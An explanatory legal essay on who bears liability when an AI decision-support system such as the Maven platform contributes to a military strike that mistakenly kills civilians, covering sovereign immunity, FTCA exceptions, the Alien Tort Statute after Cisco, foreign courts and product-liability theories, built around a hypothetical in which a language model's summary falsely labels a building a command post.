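# Legal responsibility of AI vendors and militaries for mistaken strikes

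## The parties, the kinds of responsibility and a running example

Militaries now use commercial artificial intelligence (AI) in targeting, the process by which they find, check, approve and strike targets. Most of this software gathers and ranks information for the people who decide, and does not itself fire weapons. It is usually called a decision-support system. A vendor is a company that supplies this software. It may be a developer, which trains the AI model, or an integrator, which builds the model into a military system.

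When such a system contributes to a strike that kills civilians by mistake, different parties are often responsible for the deaths under tort law, contract law and the law between states. US law matters most here because the leading vendors are American and US courts have decided most of the cases about military contractors.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to sort through drone footage. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the data-analysis company Palantir is the prime software integrator. The platform puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. The version at US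 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result, all on the same screen.

Use of the platform grew quickly during the US war with Iran, which began in February 2026. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a report from a defense conference. At the conference, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

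Much of the AI in Maven is computer vision, which labels vehicles and buildings in images. Large language models, which read and write text, came later, through a Palantir software layer that connects outside models to the platform. The first was Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of its job differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says it scanned and summarized relevant documents. That fits the BBC's description, in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), of a tool for analyzing intelligence data. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a larger role, in which commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists once damage reports came in. Klare does not separate Claude's share of that work from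 the rest of Maven's. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, denies that AI picks targets at all, though his denial deserves some discount because Palantir sells the product. Even if Claude only summarizes documents, the legal problem still arises, because a summary can give a commander false information.

Maven no longer uses Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon dropped Claude after a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on military use, and that a senior official said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier. In *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), Sankar says that by October the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google along with Nvidia's Nemotron, and that users who build AI applications choose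 the model themselves. This complicates any later lawsuit, because investigators may first have to establish which company's model produced the relevant text. Nemotron is also "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run it, so Nvidia may have had no part in operating it.

### The running example

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model and sells it to hospitals, banks and governments. An integrator connects the model to a military's targeting platform. An analyst uses the model to summarize intelligence reports on a building in a foreign country, and the summary describes the building as an enemy command post. Nothing in the reports supports this. The analyst accepts the summary, a commander approves the strike, and 100 civilians die.

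This hypothetical case is designed so that the weapon hit what the crew aimed at, nobody meant to kill civilians, and the error came from the model rather than from the reports it summarized. If the reports had been out of date, even a flawless summary would have repeated their mistake, and the families would have had very little basis for a claim against the developer. Early accounts suggested that the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 relied on out-of-date intelligence.

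### From model to strike

The developer decides what goes into the model's training, which tests the model must pass before release, and what to tell customers about its weaknesses in the documentation. Before selling the model, the developer can measure how often its summaries contain statements that are not in the source documents. It can also train the model to cite the passage behind each statement or to mark doubtful statements. It ordinarily cannot check the summary of this building, because Maven runs on classified networks and the developer's staff will see neither the reports nor the output unless the contract gives them access.

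The integrator chooses which models to offer, writes the standing instructions, determines which documents reach the model, and designs the screen on which the summary appears. The false "command post" is much easier to catch if the screen shows the source passage beside each claim than if it shows only a label and a colored icon. The integrator can also test the combined system on realistic military documents, which the developer may never have seen. But the military can do part of this work itself. CSIS describes a Maven tool that lets users build and release their own functions on top of language models without writing code. If a military unit designed the summary function in the example, the integrator has a decent argument that the customer was responsible for the faulty design.

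The suppliers of data are the agencies that gather, label and store the documents. They control how old a record is and whether it is dated, and they can check again whether a site has changed. Not all of them are military. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) points out that a growing share of the data comes from commercial brokers, who collect it from phones, cars and advertisers. In the running example this part of the chain worked, but in a real investigation someone would have to prove that with evidence held in classified files.

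The analyst is the first person who can check the summary against the reports. Opening the reports would have exposed the error, so in this example the analyst had the best chance of stopping the strike. In practice, an analyst may not have time to open them. Sankar said, in Stan's account, that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming a forty-hour week, planning time fell from about four hours of work per strike to about fourteen seconds. These figures do not measure review, because planning is a different task from verifying a target and other people also see the file, but they give an idea of the pace reviewers have to match. Toh and Ayoub note that operators are generally supposed to confirm AI-generated targets independently but may become too willing to defer to them, a tendency psychologists call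 automation bias.

Military lawyers then review the target. Albergotti writes that for sites planners select in advance, lawyers scrutinize a standing list, and there is another human review in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A legal adviser applies the law to the facts in the file. An enemy command post is a lawful target, so a file that calls the building a command post will look unremarkable. The adviser can ask what evidence supports the label and how old it is, but can seldom redo the intelligence work.

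The commander makes the decision, and the law of armed conflict, the body of treaties and custom that governs how wars are fought, places the main duty there. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, work through a case very close to the running example, which they take from a set of training cards that a British defense laboratory helped to develop. A commander orders an urgent strike on an AI system's recommendation, the recommendation rests on flawed data or analysis about civilian movements, and many civilians die. Under the treaty that binds Britain, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. (The United States has not ratified that treaty, though it too accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.)

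Sari and Evans see two ways to meet the duty. The commander can rely on the system's output, if the system is good enough at the task and relying on it is reasonable given whatever else is known. Or the commander's staff can review the output by hand, though this removes most of the reason for having the system and, with an opaque model, may mean collecting and reassessing the intelligence from scratch. Striking without either kind of reassurance, they write, is "no better than flipping a coin". They do not expect commanders to test software personally, and accept that a commander may rely on the work of the people who developed, tested and approved it. On their analysis, a commander who did everything feasible has complied with the duty even if the strike kills many people whom nobody expected to be there. The deaths of 100 civilians therefore do not by themselves show that anyone broke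 the law of armed conflict.

The chain is awkward for lawyers because the developer, who can fix the model, cannot read the reports that would reveal its mistake. The analyst can read them but cannot know how often the model errs on similar documents unless a vendor or military tester has measured the error rate and passed it on. Even the Pentagon may lack that figure. Toh and Ayoub doubt that it always has the data to monitor performance when a vendor treats the system as proprietary. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a 2026 opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that someone who sees only a final recommendation, and has seconds to act on it, exercises no meaningful independent judgment. That description seems right, but whether it excuses the person or shifts blame to whoever designed the process depends on which body of law applies.

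### Compensation, cost and what the state owes

Tort law determines who must compensate the victims. In the running example, the injured and the families of the dead would sue the military, the developer, the integrator or all of them, and the court would order compensation from any defendant it found liable.

The contracts determine who bears the cost in the end. Suppose a court orders the integrator to pay $200 million. If the developer agreed to an indemnity, a promise to cover the integrator's losses, the developer pays. If the government made that promise, taxpayers pay. The families are not parties to these contracts, which do not normally take away their claim, so the arrangement makes little difference to them as long as the integrator can pay. It matters much more to the vendors, because it determines whether a careless design ever costs them anything.

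International law governs what the state that carried out the strike owes to other states, especially the one whose people died. Soldiers' conduct counts as their state's own. A company's conduct counts only in narrower circumstances, such as when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, as Sari and Evans explain. They add that private companies are not parties to the Geneva Conventions, the core treaties on the protection of war victims, and that states have the duty to respect and ensure respect for them. A state can owe reparation under these rules even if its own courts dismiss the families' claims, and a vendor might have to pay damages for a strike in which the state broke no international rule.

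Criminal guilt is a further question, and it turns on what a person intended or knew.

### Tort, sovereign immunity and preemption

A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can award damages. The injured person, not a prosecutor, brings the case and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In negligence, the most common tort, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person or company, and caused the harm by doing so. In the running example, the two sides would strongly dispute causation. The developer would argue that the analyst's acceptance and the commander's approval were independent decisions that broke the link between the summary and the deaths. The families would answer that the product was meant for people to act on its summaries, and that the developer could foresee this result.

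Product liability is the branch of tort law that covers defective goods. A product may be defective because one copy is flawed, because its design is flawed, or because it lacks adequate warnings. In some cases the seller is liable without any proof of carelessness. The families might argue that a summary tool is defectively designed if it doesn't cite its sources. American courts have not settled whether software is a "product", and the question is harder for a model offered as an online service than for a program on a disk. Tort law also allows a court to find both the developer and the integrator at fault and divide the damages between them.

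Sovereign immunity bars suits against a government in its own courts unless the government has consented. In the United States, Congress consents by statute, mainly through the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which includes a list of exceptions. Where immunity applies, the judge dismisses the case without considering whether anyone was careless. A company does not acquire the government's immunity by signing a defense contract, although courts have developed other protections for contractors.

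Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. American tort law is mostly state law, and the US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state tort rule gives way where the two conflict. For example, a state's tort law might require a manufacturer to fit a safety device when the federal government has ordered the equipment without one. The manufacturer cannot satisfy both, and a court may hold that federal law displaces the state rule. For the families, the outcome looks the same as immunity because their case ends. But immunity depends on who the defendant is, while a vendor that relies on preemption has to identify the federal decision or interest that the claim conflicts with. In the running example, it is not obvious that the government ever decided anything about how the model should summarize a report.

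## Claims against the military in its own courts

If the military in the running example is American, the families would first sue the United States, and they would almost certainly lose. Congress lets people sue the government over its employees' carelessness, but it kept the government's immunity for combat and for injuries suffered abroad, and this strike involves both.

### What Congress agreed to

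For much of US history, people injured by careless federal employees could get compensation only if Congress passed a private bill, according to the Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) replaced that system with lawsuits against the government. It covers injuries and deaths caused by a government employee's "negligent or wrongful act or omission" on the job. The government is liable if a private person would be liable under the law of the place where the employee acted.

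So the families have to show that a government employee was careless. A language model is not an employee, and neither is the company that trained it. Congress left contractors out of the FTCA's definition of a federal agency, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). The families also cannot argue that the military should pay simply because it used a dangerous product, since the Supreme Court held in Laird v. Nelms (1972) that the FTCA does not allow liability without fault. The careless employee could be the analyst who never opened the reports, or one of the officials who put the tool into service without finding out how often it produced fabricated information.

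The case against the analyst is reasonable, because opening the reports would have exposed the error. But a court would probably never consider it, because the government can have the lawsuit dismissed if any one of the act's exceptions applies.

### Combat

The combatant-activities exception, 28 U.S.C. 2680(j), keeps the government's immunity for claims arising out of the combatant activities of the armed forces "during time of war". These activities include more than firing weapons. In Johnson v. United States (1948), a federal appeals court included work that is necessary to the fighting and directly connected with it, and gave the example of supplying ammunition to warships in a combat area. Identifying the building to bomb is surely closer to the fighting than that. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court described the exception as protecting the government's own decisions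 about combat. (Some lower courts had stretched it to cover contractors too, which was the dispute in that case.)

In Koohi v. United States (1992), which concerned an Iranian airliner that the US Navy had shot down, an appeals court held that "time of war" includes undeclared hostilities. Claimants therefore probably can't avoid the phrase by arguing that Congress last declared war in 1942. It would be harder to decide whether the phrase covers a single strike far from any continuing conflict.

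The families could also sue over something that happened well before the fighting, such as the Pentagon's decision to buy the software, since buying software in peacetime is not combat. The government would reply that the deaths still arose out of a strike, and the word "arising" gives that reply some force. Courts could well split on this. For a strike abroad, though, they would not need to decide the question, because of the next exception.

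### Injuries abroad

Under 28 U.S.C. 2680(k), the government keeps its immunity for any claim "arising in a foreign country". The building in the example was in a foreign country, but much of the carelessness may have happened in the United States, where officials chose and tested the software and where the analyst may have been working. For years, some appeals courts let people sue over injuries abroad that resulted from bad decisions made in the United States, under what was known as the headquarters doctrine.

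The Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). US drug agents believed that Humberto Alvarez-Machain, a Mexican doctor, had helped prolong the torture of one of their colleagues, and they approved a plan to hire Mexicans to seize him. The men took him from Mexico to Texas. After a US court acquitted him, he sued the United States for false arrest. An appeals court let the claim proceed because agents in Los Angeles and Washington had planned the whole operation.

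One of the justices' two main reasons for reversing concerned causation. An injury often has several legal causes, and even if the planning in California was a cause of the abduction, so were the acts of the men in Mexico. A cause in the United States therefore did not show that the claim arose there.

The other reason was the meaning of "arising in" when Congress wrote the statute. Lawyers then understood a tort claim to arise where the injury happened, and courts usually applied the law of that place. Congress did not want the government's liability to depend on foreign law. An early draft excluded only foreigners' claims that arose abroad, but Congress dropped that limit, so the family of an American who died in the same building would also be barred from suing.

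The justices also worried that the headquarters doctrine would leave little of the exception, because lawyers can trace almost any injury abroad to poor training or supervision at home. They held that the exception applies "regardless of where the tortious act or omission occurred".

This matters a great deal for AI because many of the decisions that make a targeting tool safe or unsafe are made far from the strike. If the families found a memo showing that officials in Virginia knew the model produced made-up facts and deployed it anyway, the memo would be powerful evidence of negligence, but the claim would still fail under *Sosa*. The government also needs no secret evidence to use this exception, because it only has to show where the people died.

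### Policy choices and the wrong house in Atlanta

The discretionary-function exception, 28 U.S.C. 2680(a), protects choices that the law leaves to officials' judgment, even when they choose badly. Under Berkovitz v. United States (1988), a court first asks whether the employee had a choice. An employee who broke a specific, mandatory rule had none. If the employee did have a choice, the court then asks whether it was the kind that involves public policy.

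The Pentagon's decision to use language models in targeting would very likely qualify as discretionary. The analyst's conduct is less clear. If a regulation required analysts to open the source reports, skipping them was not a discretionary act. If the regulation left that choice to the analyst, the government would argue that weighing speed against certainty is a policy judgment, and the families would argue that the analyst was just careless.

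That argument would be irrelevant to a strike abroad, but it can decide a case at home. In 2017 an FBI team in Atlanta raided the wrong house. They broke down Trina Martin's door, set off a flash-bang grenade and pointed guns at her and her partner while her seven-year-old son screamed in another room. The team leader blamed his GPS device, but the house number was on the mailbox, according to the Institute for Justice, which represents the family. Much as in the running example, a machine gave a wrong answer and a trained official acted on it without making an easy check.

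The family's case reached the Supreme Court as *Martin v. United States* (2025). The justices unanimously decided two points, which the Congressional Research Service sets out in a paper also titled *Martin v. United States* (2025). First, the government cannot defeat an FTCA claim by arguing that federal law overrides state tort law, because Congress chose to apply state law in these cases. Second, a clause that lets people sue over assaults and false arrests by federal law enforcement officers overrides the FTCA's exception for intentional torts but not its other exceptions.

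The Court left open whether the discretionary-function exception protects a raid on the wrong house. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, doubted that it does. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Federal Tort Claims Act*, calls the decision "vanishingly narrow" and predicts that the confusion in the lower courts will continue.

So far the comment has been right. In October 2026 the appeals court again held that the government was immune, but it let the family pursue the team leader personally, ABC News reported in *Appeals court says family cannot take the government to trial* (2026). The three judges said their court's earlier decisions required the ruling on the government, and they urged the full court to reconsider those decisions. By late November the full court was considering whether to do so, according to *Martin v. United States*, a page on the case by the Constitutional Accountability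 Center, a legal group.

Even a complete victory for the Martins would do little for the families in the running example, who would still face the exceptions for combat and foreign injuries.

They also could not easily sue the analyst or the commander instead. A 1988 statute makes the government the defendant when someone sues a federal employee for ordinary negligence on the job. In United States v. Smith (1991), the Supreme Court applied that rule even though the foreign-country exception then defeated the claim. The claim against the FBI team leader survived because it rests on the Constitution. Foreigners abroad have much less chance of bringing such a claim. In Hernández v. Mesa (2020), the Court refused to allow a damages suit against a US border agent who had shot a Mexican teenager across the border.

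### When the victims are American soldiers

If the building were instead an outpost full of American soldiers, their families could not sue the government either, even if the outpost were in Texas. In Feres v. United States (1950), the Supreme Court held that the FTCA does not cover injuries to service members that arise from activity "incident to service". The decision combined three cases, one about a fatal barracks fire and two about botched surgery by army doctors.

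The Supreme Court created this rule in *Feres*; the statute does not contain it. The Court reasoned that soldiers have a special relationship with the federal government and already receive benefits for injury and death. Later decisions added that lawsuits could damage discipline by inviting judges to second-guess orders. Critics find this reasoning unconvincing, partly because Congress wrote a narrower exception for combat, which suggests that it expected soldiers to have some claims outside combat. Justice Scalia thought *Feres* was wrongly decided, and Justice Thomas has repeatedly asked the Court to reconsider it. In 2019 Congress created a claims process for malpractice by military doctors but left the rule in place.

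*Feres* protects the government but not its suppliers, so injured soldiers have a strong reason to sue a company instead. Winston Hencely, the soldier in the 2026 case, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when a suicide bomber attacked a US base in Afghanistan. Sovereign immunity barred him from suing the government, as the dissenting justices noted, so he sued the contractor that employed the bomber.

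A contractor sued by an injured serviceman may find it hard to pass the cost on to the government. In Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States (1977), the Supreme Court held that a supplier in this position could not use the Federal Tort Claims Act to recover its losses from the government. Unless its contract provides otherwise, an AI vendor could therefore end up paying for an accident that was mostly the military's fault.

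### What foreign families can still ask for

The Foreign Claims Act of 1942 offers compensation without a lawsuit. Military claims commissions can generally pay people in foreign countries up to $100,000 for deaths, injuries and property damage that US forces cause. For example, a family can file a claim if an army truck hits their child. But the act excludes harm that results "directly or indirectly" from an act of US forces in combat.

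A small exception covers some aircraft accidents and malfunctions on the way to or from a combat mission, such as a bomb that comes loose too early. It would not help here, because the aircraft and the bomb worked as intended. A family that loses before the commission cannot challenge the decision in court.

The remaining option is an ex gratia payment, which the military makes without accepting any legal duty to pay. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes these payments as expressions of condolence, sympathy or goodwill. They are not an admission of wrongdoing or meant as compensation for a loss. Congress authorized $3 million a year for them with no geographic limit, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide*. If the military spent a full year's funding on the running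 example, it would pay $30,000 for each of the 100 deaths.

The US military has spent very little on condolence payments. It made at least 65 in 2019, The Intercept (2020) reported. Just Security's *For Another Year, DoD Fails to Make Condolence Payments* (2024) counts none in 2020, one in 2021 and none in 2022, although Congress had authorized $9 million over those three years.

One explanation is that the US had fewer troops on the ground. Luke Hartig, a former counterterrorism official in the Obama White House, told The Intercept that troops in places like Afghanistan made it easier to assess damage and hand over money. He did not fully accept having fewer troops elsewhere as a reason for paying nobody there.

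A family also has little chance of payment unless the military accepts that it caused the death. For the first half of 2019, the monitoring group Airwars estimated that the US-led coalition had killed between 415 and 1,029 civilians in Syria, while the Pentagon acknowledged 21.

The military may also acknowledge civilian deaths and still make no payment. In its report on 2025, the department accepts that three strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians and injured 243. (The report's text and table give different death counts for one strike, and if the text is right the total is 132 dead.) For each strike, the report states that an ex gratia payment was "not appropriate", without giving a reason. The military had investigated the deaths, and that year it had the authority and money to pay.

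### Israel, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands

Other countries also protect their militaries from claims over combat, to very different degrees. Israel's protection is among the broadest. A 1952 statute exempts the state from liability for combat action, and parliament has since widened the definition of that term. A 2012 amendment also blocks claims by residents of a territory that the government has declared hostile, whether or not the harm came from combat. The government declared Gaza hostile in 2014. In 2022 the Israeli Supreme Court upheld the amendment in the case of a Gaza teenager whom soldiers had shot, so a family in Gaza has no realistic claim over a mistaken strike.

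British courts recognize combat immunity, under which soldiers owe no duty of care in the heat of battle. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court read this immunity narrowly and, by four votes to three, let soldiers and bereaved families pursue claims about equipment and training, because the ministry had made many of those decisions far from the fighting. The ruling is nearly the reverse of *Feres*, and it suggests that a British soldier could sue over the purchase of badly tested targeting software even if the commander who relied on it was immune.

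Foreign civilians have a harder time suing in Britain. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the Crown act of state doctrine can bar tort claims over overseas military operations that the government authorized. A 2021 statute also limits judges' power to allow late claims from overseas operations, generally barring them after six years.

Germany's leading case arose from a 2009 airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan. After an informant wrongly reported that only insurgents were present, a German colonel called in US aircraft against two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The bombs killed about 100 people, many of them civilians. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice rejected the families' claims. It held that the law on state liability does not cover the army's combat missions abroad, and that the colonel had not breached his duties in any case, given what he could have known.

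The Constitutional Court let that result stand in 2020 but questioned the first holding. A future German claim might therefore succeed in principle, though families would still have to show that the commander should have known better. That could be difficult if the false report came from a normally reliable AI system.

Dutch courts have been more willing to examine the strike itself. In 2022 a court in The Hague held the state liable for bombing a walled farmhouse in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the state had not adequately explained why it considered the building a military target. A Dutch court that took the same approach to the running example would ask for the basis of the "command post" label, and the state would have none to give.

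In 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, setting off explosives inside that destroyed the surrounding neighborhood and killed at least 70 civilians. Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state in The Hague. In January 2025 an independent commission found that the Dutch had relied heavily on American intelligence about the target. By then the victims had won no compensation in the lawsuit, and the government had paid for reconstruction projects in the town rather than for individual losses.

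## Finding a law under which victims can sue the vendor

Companies do not share the government's immunity, so families who cannot sue the military will turn to the developer and the integrator. The families first need a cause of action, a legal rule that entitles them to damages. For decades, foreigners harmed abroad often sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a US law from 1789, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended almost all of those suits.

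### The Alien Tort Statute after Cisco

The Alien Tort Statute (ATS) lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a tort "committed in violation of the law of nations", an old name for international law. Hardly anyone used it for nearly two centuries. In 1980, an appeals court allowed relatives of a Paraguayan teenager to sue over his death under torture. Human rights lawyers then began using the statute to sue officials and later companies.

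The statute gives courts the power to hear cases but does not list the wrongs that foreigners can sue over. In *Sosa*, the 2004 decision that also ended the headquarters doctrine, the justices suggested that judges could occasionally recognize claims for violations of the most firmly established international rules.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) ended that possibility. The facts partly resemble those of a targeting case. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China persecutes, alleged that the American company Cisco had built a surveillance system that helped the Chinese government find them, and that officials then tortured them. They accused Cisco of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong.

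On June 23, six justices held that courts may not create new causes of action under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Barrett reasoned that this power belongs to Congress and that suits about international law nearly always affect foreign policy. She left alone three offenses that the English jurist William Blackstone listed in 1769, none of which resembles an airstrike: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

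The plaintiffs had also used the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture or extrajudicial killing. The Court held that "subjects" does not cover people who only help, and only Justice Sotomayor disagreed on this point. Even without that ruling, the act would have been of little use against an AI vendor, because it applies to individuals, not companies, and only to abuses committed under the authority of a foreign nation, which excludes American strikes.

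The *Cisco* ruling probably hurts the families in the running example less than its coverage suggests. An ATS claim required a violation of international law, and a commander who reasonably relied on a false summary may not have committed one. The ruling gives much more protection to a vendor accused of knowingly helping a government commit atrocities. It also removes a tool that plaintiffs could bargain with. Few plaintiffs won a final judgment under the ATS, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted, but many more obtained large settlements.

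### The Abu Ghraib verdict

*Cisco* also undid a rare victory over a military contractor. In 2003, interrogators from the Virginia company CACI worked at Abu Ghraib, a US-run prison in Iraq where guards and interrogators abused detainees. Former detainees sued CACI in 2008 with 20 causes of action, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*, but only two remained by trial. Both were ATS claims, one for conspiracy to commit torture and the other for conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment.

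In November 2024 a jury ordered CACI to pay each of three men $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, a total of $42 million. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, upheld the verdict by two votes to one on March 12, 2026. CACI had argued that the ATS did not apply to events in Iraq. The majority answered that the United States, not Iraq, controlled the prison at the time, and that some of CACI's relevant conduct took place in the United States, including hiring the interrogators and trying to cover up the abuse.

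After *Cisco*, the men argued that their claims corresponded to piracy, one of the three surviving offenses. The argument had some basis, because the Fourth Circuit had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) recounts. But the court's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), issued on August 28, reversed the judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The unsigned opinion does not discuss piracy. Judge Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, wrote in a separate concurrence that piracy means robbery at sea and that the men had never pleaded it.

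The reversal did not change what the jury found about CACI's conduct. The men lost because, after 18 years, their case rested entirely on a kind of claim that the Supreme Court had just abolished. The families in the running example would therefore be safer pleading several kinds of claim.

### Which court

Victims are left with ordinary tort law. A tort claim is traditionally "transitory", meaning that the victim can sue wherever a court has power over the wrongdoer. A US company can always be sued in the state where it has its headquarters. Foreign families can sue in that state's courts, or usually in a federal court if they claim more than $75,000.

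The plaintiffs in *Cisco* are trying another way into federal court, arguing that the ATS still lets federal judges hear state tort claims when the tort also violated international law. Both sides filed briefs on the question in September, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II*. Even if the plaintiffs win, the ruling may not help families much after an honest mistake, because the families would still have to show a violation of international law.

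The most encouraging precedent for foreign families is the case against Chiquita, a banana company that pleaded guilty to paying a Colombian paramilitary group that murdered civilians. Victims' relatives lost their Alien Tort Statute claims, but in 2024 a Florida jury applied Colombian tort law and awarded $38.3 million over eight deaths. Just Security's *The Chiquita Verdict Expands International Human Rights Liability for Corporate Conduct Abroad* explains that Chiquita had first asked the judge to send the claims to Colombia under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case better heard elsewhere. The judge refused because suing there would have put the families and their lawyers in danger.

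An AI vendor would almost certainly make the same request. Families from a country at war with the United States, or one whose courts had collapsed, would have a good answer. Families from a stable country with working courts would have a weaker answer, though they could point out that the evidence about training and testing is in the United States.

### Whose law

The court then decides which place's tort law applies. American states use different tests. Many look for the place with the most significant relationship to the dispute and start from where the injury happened. California compares the interests of the governments involved.

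These tests do not always select the law of the country where people died. In October 2025 a New York jury found the French bank BNP Paribas liable for helping Sudan's government commit abuses and awarded three Sudanese plaintiffs almost $21 million. *Kashef v. BNP Paribas* (Hon, 2026) explains that the case went to the jury under Swiss law because the bank's Geneva branch had handled the transactions. By the same reasoning, a court could apply California law to a developer that trained and tested its model in San Francisco. In the Chiquita litigation the trial judge held that American states' tort laws did not apply to the company's conduct in Colombia, but an AI developer does most of its relevant work in its home country.

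If the law of the country struck does apply, it may give victims little recourse. In the CACI case, the trial judge held in 2013 that Iraqi law governed the ordinary tort claims and that an order of the US-led occupation authority shielded contractors from liability under that law. A higher court set the ruling aside for other reasons, but the ordinary tort claims never reached a jury.

Foreign law can also be unclear. Freshfields' *The 11th Circuit Casts Doubt on Terrorism Jury Verdict* (2026), a law firm's account of the Chiquita appeal, reports that Chiquita wanted the case dismissed because Colombian law was unclear and, it argued, an American judge may not fill the gaps with American rules. At the January hearing, two of the appeals judges worried that the jury had received the wrong standard of causation. The gaps would be much wider in an AI case, since few countries' courts have considered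 whether a developer is liable for what its model writes.

Victims of mistaken strikes cannot safely rely on either verdict. BNP Paribas has appealed too, with support from the Swiss and US governments, and the appeal was still pending in August, according to BNP Paribas' *Sudan Litigation* (2025), a page the bank keeps updated. Both companies had pleaded guilty to crimes over the payments at issue. A vendor that lawfully sold software to the US military would be a much more sympathetic defendant, and the US government would have a stronger reason to support it.

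### Time limits

California gives people two years to sue over an injury or death. That period can start later, once they have reason to suspect that a product was involved, so a claim could still be on time if the military takes years to disclose that an AI model summarized the intelligence. But California also generally rejects a claim that arose abroad if that country's deadline has passed, so foreign families may have to meet both deadlines.

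In the Chiquita litigation, some relatives waited while others tried to bring a class action on everyone's behalf, and filed their own suits only after it failed. The court dismissed those suits because Colombian law, unlike federal law, had not paused the filing deadline during the attempted class action, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chiquita Liable for Financing Colombian Paramilitary Death Squads*. The safest course for the families of strike victims is to sue early, even before they know which company's model was involved.

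### What the families must prove

The families would probably plead negligence, defective design and failure to warn together. These claims depend on different evidence, but all three require proof that the vendor's failing helped cause the deaths, which is difficult to show when a human approved the strike.

A negligence claim concerns the company's behavior, so the families would look for test results that the developer ignored, or tests that a careful company would have run and this one did not. They could also use a rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under this rule, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable to third parties if the recipient reasonably relies on it and takes an action that was likely to endanger them. This fits the running example closely, but courts developed the rule for people who make statements, and it is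 unclear whether a developer "gives" the information in a summary that nobody at the company wrote or saw.

Under a design claim in California, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. Many other states expect the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. The obvious alternative is a version that cites its sources, but the families would need evidence that it would have changed the outcome, since an analyst who had no time to open the reports might not have followed the citations either.

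To win a failure-to-warn claim, the families must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not warn about it adequately. Nearly every developer tells customers that its model can make mistakes, but this general warning may not be enough if the developer's own tests showed, say, that one summary in 50 misidentified a building, and it did not disclose the figure. The families would also have to show that the military would have acted differently if it had known of the danger.

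### Whether a model's answer is a product

The families have a strong reason to call the model a product, since they might then not have to prove carelessness. But a product is traditionally a physical object, and courts have long been reluctant to extend the term to information. A summary of intelligence reports looks very much like information.

The leading case for the vendor is Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that the publisher was not liable, because a book's paper and binding are a product but its ideas are not, and because the publisher had no duty to check those ideas. The judges feared that liability would lead authors and publishers to hold back useful ideas.

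The same court had reached a different result six years earlier, in Brocklesby v. United States (1985). A cargo plane had crashed in Alaska, killing all six people on board. The crew had used a landing chart that the publisher Jeppesen made by converting a written government procedure into a diagram. Jeppesen argued that it should not be liable for a flaw in the government's procedure. The court upheld the verdict against the company. It treated the chart as a product and noted that Jeppesen was able to detect an error in the procedure and ask the government to correct it.

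In *Winter* the judges explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass, since both are technical tools that people use directly. The encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use a compass. The judges added that software might also count as a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

An intelligence summary is prose, like the encyclopedia, but analysts use it much as pilots use a chart, to act quickly on technical information that they may have no time to check. The fear of silencing authors also seems misplaced for a classified summary that a machine wrote for one customer. On balance, *Brocklesby* looks like the better comparison. It might even help families when the military's own intelligence was wrong, but Jeppesen could read the procedure that it turned into a chart, whereas the developer of a model on a classified network cannot read the reports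 that the model summarizes. The argument is stronger against an integrator that can read them.

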